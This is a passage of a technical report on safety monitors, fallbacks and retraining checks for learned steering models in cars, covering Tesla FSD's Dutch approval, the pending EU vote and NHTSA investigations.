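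Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car would need 50 metres but have only 39. Allowing for infinitely hard braking would raise the required distance to 95 metres, because the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary. Traffic could not flow normally at that distance. They want regulators to choose the values, which is reasonable because the choice determines how much risk to accept to keep roads usable.

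*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the rules of RSS are not expressed in formal logic, so nobody can derive all their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly closes this gap with a proof in a theorem-proving program, and shows how to produce code to which the proof still applies. But the paper covers only movement along the road, and a steering monitor also has to deal with movement across it.

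RSS also needs correct positions and speeds. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the formula cannot calculate the gap to it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites follow-up work that includes versions allowing for uncertain perception. The formula is a good check on lane changes, but like other measures of the distance between vehicles, it cannot detect drift on an empty road. Lane keeping therefore requires a separate check against the road edge.

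### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

The input check is meant to catch scenes for which the model's training did not prepare it. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested one way to do this. A large general-purpose vision network turns each camera image into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. A second program learns how these features are distributed across the training images, then gives each new image a score:

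familiarity = log p(features of the new image)

The monitor treats an image as unfamiliar if it scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms. Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of normal images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it accepted by mistake. The table gives results for one of their strongest combinations.

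| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% |
| Artificial objects added to the scene | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The monitor also caught nearly all images with artificial raindrops on the lens, so a manufacturer that tested only with such images would badly overestimate how well the monitor works in real rain.

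A monitor that rejects 5% of normal images raises far too many false alarms for a car, about 1,800 an hour at ten images a second. If one image in 1,000 really shows an unfamiliar obstacle, the monitor would flag about 30 of the 36 such images in that hour, and only one alarm in 60 would be genuine. Research scores can hide this problem because they often summarise performance over all possible thresholds, while a car has to use one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that some detectors with useful overall scores for some kinds of anomaly did poorly at a fixed threshold. In an extreme case from surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) found that catching 90% of abnormal frames produced a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, which is 89% of all frames at ten frames a second.

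Waiting for several suspicious images in a row reduces false alarms but takes time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a detector that gathers evidence over time to detect when predictions of other road users' paths become unreliable. Detection took 8.2 time steps on average when the detector had full information about how the errors would change. Without that information it took 12.4, although the false-alarm rate stayed stable. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, even the shorter delay exceeds the 0.55 seconds available to stop a wrong steering command. Such a detector is better suited to slowing the car as fog thickens than to catching a swerve in time.

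A scene's familiarity also does not reliably show whether it is dangerous. Keser and colleagues tested their monitor on networks that label each part of a road scene. On images from Indian roads, which differed from the training data, one network's accuracy score rose from 43.6 to 49.4 when they kept only the most familiar quarter of the images. The familiarity score therefore gives some indication of the risk of error, but a car cannot discard three-quarters of its camera images to gain about six points. The score would also give no warning about a model that steers by tail lights, because a lorry ahead is a very familiar sight on a motorway.

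If a system cannot detect that it has left its intended conditions, Regulation No. 171 requires the manufacturer to document this limitation and justify why the system is still safe. This requirement is sensible for any learned steering model, whether or not a driver supervises it.

### What developers say they use

NVIDIA says its driving software, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has two complete systems. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end AI system and a "parallel classical safety stack" that keeps the vehicle within safe boundaries. NVIDIA calls the second system's perception and planning safety-certified. In the CLA, a driver supervises both systems. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a secondary report of a demonstration, says that both systems run on one chip and that the car chooses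 the safer and more comfortable of their paths, usually the AI's. If that is right, the program that chooses between the paths also needs verification, because an error in it could discard the safer path.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's AI-based checking layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. A learned monitor may recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but engineers cannot verify it the way they would verify a short program. A reasonable compromise would let the learned monitor reject paths that meet the fixed limits but never approve one that breaks them.

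The robotaxi company Zoox claims the clearest separation between the checker and the main driving system. Zoox's account, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's path is safe. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions, not independent certification.

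Openpilot uses a much simpler monitor. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a separate circuit board between the computer and the car that limits the commands and cancels control when the driver brakes. Openpilot's developers say that functional safety therefore does not depend on the neural network. Their argument relies on a supervising driver and on the premise that "doing nothing is always a safe option". That premise does not hold for a driverless car, which would leave the road if it did nothing in a bend.

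### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor is most useful when it catches the errors the model makes. Suppose the model plans a dangerous path once per 10,000 km and the monitor misses one such path in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once per 10 million km. But if 5% of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as spray on a shared camera, one gets through about every 196,000 km. Improving the monitor in other conditions could raise that distance to at most 200,000 km.

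Separate software doesn't remove this problem if both programs use the same sensors. *Director Collision Avoidance System*, a job advertisement on Climatebase, says Zoox's collision avoidance algorithms use data from lidar, radar, cameras and infrared sensors. This variety helps because lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a shadow would not register as an object. But if the main system uses the same units, a fault in their power supply or mounting could affect both systems.

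A check is riskier when it shares a neural network with the driving system it checks. A forum post, *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, reproduces a passage from Waymo's 2025 description of its AI, in which one part of the network generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo calls its validation layer separate, and the layer may well have other sources of information. But an assessor should find out what the layer can still detect when those signals are wrong.

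A monitor can also miss an error if it relies on the same predictions as the system it checks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox reported that its car could predict with too much confidence that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would continue into its lane. If the vehicle stopped instead, the car might respond too late to avoid a collision. A monitor that used the same prediction would have approved the path, but one that also accounted for the possibility that the vehicle would stop could have rejected it.

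A stored map gives the monitor a source of information that spray and shadows cannot affect. However, the map may be wrong at roadworks, and the monitor would then try to steer the car back into the closed lane when the model has correctly followed the cones.

### When the monitor causes the danger

A monitor that checks ten paths a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one good path in a million, it intervenes without cause about once every 28 hours. At 100 km/h, the model in the example above plans a dangerous path once every 100 hours. The monitor would therefore make between three and four false interventions for each necessary one. This ratio may be acceptable if a false intervention means slowing gently, but not if it means braking hard in front of a lorry.

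Steering limits can also block a manoeuvre that the car needs. To move two metres sideways around a fallen ladder, a car takes 1.15 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², but only 0.82 seconds at 6 m/s², if the tyres have enough grip. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 10 metres further in the extra time. A higher limit for emergencies would solve this, but the monitor would then have to detect the emergency independently of the model. Under Regulation No. 171, a driver-assistance system may not suppress automatic emergency braking, but it may suppress emergency steering functions where the rules for those functions allow it.

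Correcting a path can be worse than accepting or rejecting it. If the model's path passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and the monitor shifts the path to keep the car inside the lane, the car may pass with only 50 centimetres. The monitor should check the corrected path again, including its distance from other road users, before the car follows it.

### Steering to a safe stop

A car braking at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, and it has to steer throughout. In a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that went straight would use up a 0.9-metre margin after about 42 metres. The fallback therefore needs a path that remains usable if the cameras fail. One solution is to store the last path that passed every check. A six-second path at 30 m/s is 180 metres long, just enough for this stop, but traffic may move into it while the car is slowing down.

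Simulations can make fallbacks look better than they are. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tested a monitor that switched from a learned model to a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator. The rule-based driver had a detailed map and the true positions of all other vehicles. A real fallback has to estimate these, possibly with the same sensors whose failure caused the switch.

The danger may continue after the car stops. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox reported that in rare cases a stationary car could fail to keep detecting a person lying right beside it and move off. Stopping in a motorway lane also exposes passengers to traffic from behind. A safe stop therefore requires choosing where to stop and setting a rule for when the car may move again.

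### What to verify before deployment

Engineers can check a simple monitor more completely than the model it supervises. They can prove that its code never passes a command above the steering limit, and that its distance calculation matches the formula. They also have to measure the longest delay between a bad path and the front wheels' response, with the car's computer fully loaded, because a correction that has only half a second to work could come too late even if the average delay is short.

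The team can measure how often the monitor misses a dangerous path by feeding it deliberately bad ones. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Many of the bad paths should be errors that a search found in the actual model, because invented errors tend to be obvious, such as a sharp turn into a barrier, while the model may steer slowly across a lane line in a bend.

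To establish that the model and the monitor fail independently, the team has to subject both to the same cause at the same time, for example by spraying a shared camera, shifting its mounting by a degree or loading an outdated map, and count how often both fail. Multiplying their separate failure rates cannot establish independence. An assessor should see a list of everything the two share, including sensors, computers, power supply, maps, predictions and training data. Any learned component in the monitor also needs the data and behaviour checks applied to the steering model.

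False interventions are easier to measure, because the monitor can run in ordinary cars without controlling the steering while engineers review every path it would have rejected. It takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a false intervention to show that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, and a fleet of 100 cars can cover that in a few days. For rare events, The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox keeps a set of avoidance scenarios in which its robotaxi must at least match a competent human. The team should run such scenarios with the monitor switched on and off. Otherwise, a monitor that prevents lane departures but causes collisions the car would have avoided would look like an improvement.

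The fallback needs its own trials under the worst permitted starting conditions, such as top speed in the tightest bend on a wet road, with each sensor disabled in turn. Each trial should continue after the car stops until it has moved off again, with a dummy lying beside one of its wheels.

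## Approval and retraining in practice

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), known as FSD. It was the system's first approval in Europe, where Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways. Tesla said in 2024 that a new version had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single end-to-end network trained on video. RDW therefore had to judge a learned steering model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a WP.29 paper on AI had warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems.

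RDW approved FSD as driver assistance. In April it stressed that a car with FSD is "not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. A driver who ignores repeated warnings temporarily loses access to the system.

The driver's supervision is therefore part of the safety argument:

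uncorrected errors per km = model's dangerous errors per km × share the driver fails to correct

Suppose the model makes one dangerous steering error per 1,000 km and drivers fail to correct one in 1,000 of these errors. One error per million km then goes uncorrected. If a better model makes one error per 10,000 km, but drivers come to trust it and miss one in 100, the rate of uncorrected errors is the same. An authority therefore has to examine how well people supervise the system as closely as it examines the model's steering.

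### A national exemption with European effect

RDW used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an exemption procedure for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover. FSD needed the exemption because it does not fully comply with R171, the UN rule on supervised systems. The European Commission is examining whether FSD is nevertheless equally safe, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). The Dutch approval is provisional, and other countries may recognise it on their own territory. *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), from the Italian motoring site SicurAUTO.it, reports that eleven had done so by 19 November. Ford had obtained approval for its hands-free BlueCruise system under the same article, but only for certain motorways.

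The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of national experts, decides whether the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. If it votes yes, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting R171 to the new technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that this turns a vote on one product into a major policy decision made behind closed doors. If the committee votes no, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national recognitions based on it would end too.

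### What RDW tested and what it disclosed

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW did over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe and compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas that did not have the system. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

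This is a substantial programme, and an authority that drives the car itself does not have to rely entirely on the manufacturer's claims. But 1.8 million km is a short distance for detecting rare steering errors. If a dangerous error occurs on average once per million km, there is a 17% chance that the data contain none, and this rises to 84% for an error that occurs once per 10 million km.

RDW has not published its test criteria or results, and says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Its explanation does not cover the training recordings or the cues the network uses to steer, so outsiders cannot tell whether RDW examined either.

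RDW says that by June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with FSD "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define a relevant incident. If the term means a death, the record is very weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average about 0.16 deaths over that distance at the American rate for early 2025. If it means any crash with an injury, the record is more informative, though it still reflects the model and its drivers together. RDW also softened its April claim that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, saying in June that it was "at least as safe".

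A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), raised doubts about the evidence Tesla sent to regulators across Europe. Tesla compared cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), driven by its own professional drivers, with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too little distance to compare crash rates, so Tesla used proxies such as honking, infrequent use of the indicators, hard cornering and automatic emergency braking. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

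The objection to using professional drivers was right, because they probably correct more of the model's errors than an owner would after months of uneventful commuting. The substitute measures are also a poor test of steering, because a car can drift slowly over a lane line without affecting any of them.

Reuters also reviewed correspondence in which Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back RDW's examination and pushed, with some success, to set the examination's terms and methods. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. RDW did not comment on the correspondence, but said it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently and that contact with them is a routine part of its work.

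### The objections and the changes Tesla made

Six days after the approval, ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW for the evidence behind its claim that FSD makes roads safer. ETSC also asked whether RDW had tested the car at night and in other countries, how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, and whether the cabin sensors notice a driver who is holding a phone. According to EVMagz, authorities in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had reservations about the name, speeding and icy roads. (Denmark and Finland have since recognised the approval.)

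In July the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD in parts of Brussels with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and tried to overtake cyclists in streets where they have priority. Drivers could set FSD to exceed the limit by up to 50%. The extra speed also affects steering, because driving 50% faster around the same bend raises sideways acceleration by 125%.

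Tesla made two sets of changes, which RDW approved. On 3 November, Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving and cut the maximum speed margin to 10%, which resets to zero at every start. On 16 November, it introduced earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which SicurAUTO.it summarises, rejects these changes as insufficient. ETSC argues that R171 forbids any preset margin above the speed limit the system detects. It also wants drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, as Italy requires even with FSD switched on.

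ETSC also cited American investigations of FSD. RDW says the European and American software versions are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to apply an American crash rate to European cars, and RDW was consistent, since the driving data it describes came from Europe. But an assessor can still use the American failures to decide what to test. RDW could have tested the European version in similar scenes, but it did not say in its June explanation whether it had.

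### Where the EU vote stands

In early December 2026 the committee had still not voted. It had discussed FSD at two meetings, and the Commission then moved the next one from 1 to 15 December without giving a reason, according to RTTNews' *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026). The agenda now lists a "possible vote", so the committee could postpone the decision again. Jakobi reports that the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

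Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The French magazine Tesla Mag calculates in *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) that the twelve countries that already allow FSD have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports a swift European approval, would bring the share to 47.1%, and adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, so at least one more country would have to agree. A country that recognises the Dutch approval is not obliged to vote for EU approval. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France has refused to authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the French government has not made its position public. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected.

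### Why retraining is different from an ordinary update

An assessor can check Tesla's November changes one at a time, for example by trying to set a margin of 11%, but retraining a steering model doesn't produce a list of changes to check. The network uses largely the same weights in every scene, so training it on 1,000 extra clips of gantry shadows may also change how it steers through a wet bend. The effect is usually small, but nobody can tell from the new clips where it will be large. UniAD, for example, hit stationary vehicles less often after retraining but oncoming ones more often.

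GlobalAutoRegs reports that a WP.29 text treats a retrained model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again, and does not allow regulated safety systems to keep learning in customers' cars. The manufacturer must install each new version through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 (R156).

R156 requires manufacturers to have a certified software update management system. Before each update, a manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If so, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which may require further tests or a new approval. The manufacturer must also record which software each vehicle has. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) describes a proposal to link the regulation's accompanying guide to ISO 24089, the standard for software updates in vehicles.

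R156 works well when engineers know what they have changed. The manufacturer of a retrained steering model knows that the update affects steering, but needs tests to find out how. Repeating an 18-month assessment would also be impractical for a model that changes every few months. The Dutch proposal to audit the retraining process instead of approving each model addresses this problem, but a sound process can still produce a model that steers badly in some situations. The authority therefore needs a quick way to check each retrained model for such faults.

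### Checking a new version against the old one

The comparison depends on knowing which model is in which car. A version name is not enough if the same name covers different weights, camera settings or maps. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a September 2025 proposal would require test reports under UN rules to identify the software in the tested vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, is a good example of what else to record. For every reported incident, NHTSA asked for the vehicle software, FSD software and map versions. For every relevant change, it asked for the reason, the versions before and after, the date cars could receive it and the evidence that it would reduce failures.

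Regression tests then rerun scenes that earlier versions have already faced, above all those in which they failed. The total number of failures can be misleading. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 60:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 9,875 | 25 |
| Old model fails | 65 | 35 |

A retrained model may perform better on average than the old one but fail in, say, 25 scenes that the old one handled. If ten of those failures are swerves towards oncoming traffic, the manufacturer should not release the new model. An assessor should therefore see the individual scenes as well as the total. If the model generates its paths partly at random, engineers have to run each scene many times, because the result can differ between runs.

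The tests also need to include variations of each past failure, because a repair may not fully fix the problem. This happened with Waymo's recall for driving past stopped school buses. According to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026), Waymo reported that it had finished updating its cars by 17 November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate and why the violations had continued. The fault concerned stopping, but a steering repair can fail in the same way.

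To find steering changes outside the known test scenes, engineers can run the old and retrained models on a large sample of ordinary recordings and list every scene in which the planned paths differ by more than a set distance. In the earlier motorway example, where the car may move 40 centimetres from the lane centre, 20 centimetres would be a reasonable threshold. People have to review the listed scenes because some of the differences will be improvements.

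The authority and the manufacturer should agree in advance which results reopen the approval. Reasonable grounds would be the return of an old serious failure, a new failure that could cause an injury, an unexplained group of large path differences, or any change to the sensors, the permitted roads or the driver's role. Other updates could go ahead with a record that the authority may inspect. The authority should also keep some scenes secret and itself test each new version on them, so that the manufacturer cannot train for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA set up a workshop in October 2026 where authorities can compare how they apply R185 and GTR 26. That workshop would be a good place to agree common thresholds.

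### Staged release and a way back

A manufacturer can limit the harm from a fault that all these tests miss by giving the new model to a few cars first. If 1,000 cars each drive 50 km a day, it takes 60 days without a dangerous steering error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one per million km. Three error-free weeks would show only that it is below one per 350,000 km, so a short first stage can reveal frequent faults but not rare ones.

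*Tesla's FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* (Paul) reports that Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected US customers in November 2026 and planned a wider release for December. Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better than its predecessor. An assessor would need to know how Tesla defined those situations, how many there were, and how many the old version handled better.

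R156 requires that a car can restore the previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but steers badly. For that case, the manufacturer has to keep the previous model available, test that it still works with the current maps and camera software, and decide beforehand what will trigger a return to it. Going back also restores the old model's faults, so if the manufacturer retrained because the old model swerved at shadows, it may be safer to switch the feature off until a third version is ready.

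Updates are a further complication in supervised cars, because drivers learn where a particular version makes mistakes. Someone who has watched FSD take the same bend safely for six months may look away there the morning after an update. Drivers should know when the model has changed, and the system could monitor their attention more strictly for the first few weeks.

### What monitoring adds

RDW has temporarily increased Tesla's reporting on FSD from yearly to monthly. The United States publishes much of the crash data that companies must report to NHTSA, including data on crashes that happened with driver assistance in use. ETSC wants the EU to require public reporting too.

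Crashes are too rare to give early warning of a problem with a retrained model. In the recordings the European Commission used to study safety indicators, crashes and near-crashes together were almost five times as common as crashes alone, so counting both would reveal a change in the rate much sooner. Near-crashes are a useful indicator only if they rise and fall with crashes, and recordings of human drivers cannot establish this for a neural network.

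Distance to the vehicle ahead, the study's best indicator, scored 0.883, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. It would still be a poor alarm because crashes are rare. If one short stretch of driving in a million ends in a crash, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes but also flags 20% of normal stretches would produce about 200,000 false alarms for every crash that occurs.

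The share of flagged stretches is more useful for comparing versions of the model. If it rises from 20% to 23% on the same roads after an update, engineers have a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. For steering, they should count unplanned line crossings and measure how often and how sharply drivers correct the wheel. A single correction is weak evidence of a fault, because drivers sometimes intervene out of habit or impatience, but 30 corrections in the same bend in one week probably mean the new model handles it badly.

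### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Many reports describe cars that drove through red lights, in some cases after stopping first. In 22 other reports, cars steered into opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Many of the reports are owners' complaints that NHTSA has yet to verify. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

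An earlier investigation, from October 2024, concerns crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla has developed an update, but by its own analysis it might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also said limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the 2024 version with the end-to-end network, so it may provide little evidence about learned steering.

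In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* described both investigations as ongoing in June. Electrek reports a third investigation, into Tesla's crash reporting.

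In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) identified three further deadly crashes from federal records, though redactions in those records limit what the public can learn.

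### What earlier checks might have caught

The late warnings in poor visibility were probably the easiest fault to find before release. Engineers could have gradually added glare or dust to recorded drives and measured how long before a collision the warning came. At 110 km/h a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds, so a warning one second before impact is plainly too late. Because these conditions are common and easy to reproduce, a manufacturer can find the fault without millions of miles of driving.

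An independent path check could have stopped some of the cars that entered opposing lanes, if it had a reliable map or its own lane estimate. It could not forbid every crossing of a double yellow line, because a car may have to cross one to pass a broken-down lorry, so it would also have to check for oncoming traffic.

NHTSA has not published a cause for the red-light incidents. The network may have learned to start moving when traffic beside it moved or when another lane's light turned green. Testing it on pairs of scenes that differ only in the car's own signal would show whether it had. Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. No manufacturer can test every junction in advance, but grouping reports by location could reveal a repeated fault after two or three events. The junction and others like it then belong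 in the regression tests for every later version.

NHTSA's main question is whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it. At R171's limit on sideways acceleration, a wrong steering command can move a car's tyres across the lane line in about 0.8 seconds. At a third of that acceleration, it takes 1.3 seconds. In that time, a driver whose hands are in their lap has to notice the error, reach for the wheel and turn it. A manufacturer can test this before approval by deliberately introducing steering errors on a closed track and measuring how far the car moves before the driver corrects it. The drivers should be ordinary owners who have used the system for several weeks, since Tesla's professional drivers would be expecting an error.
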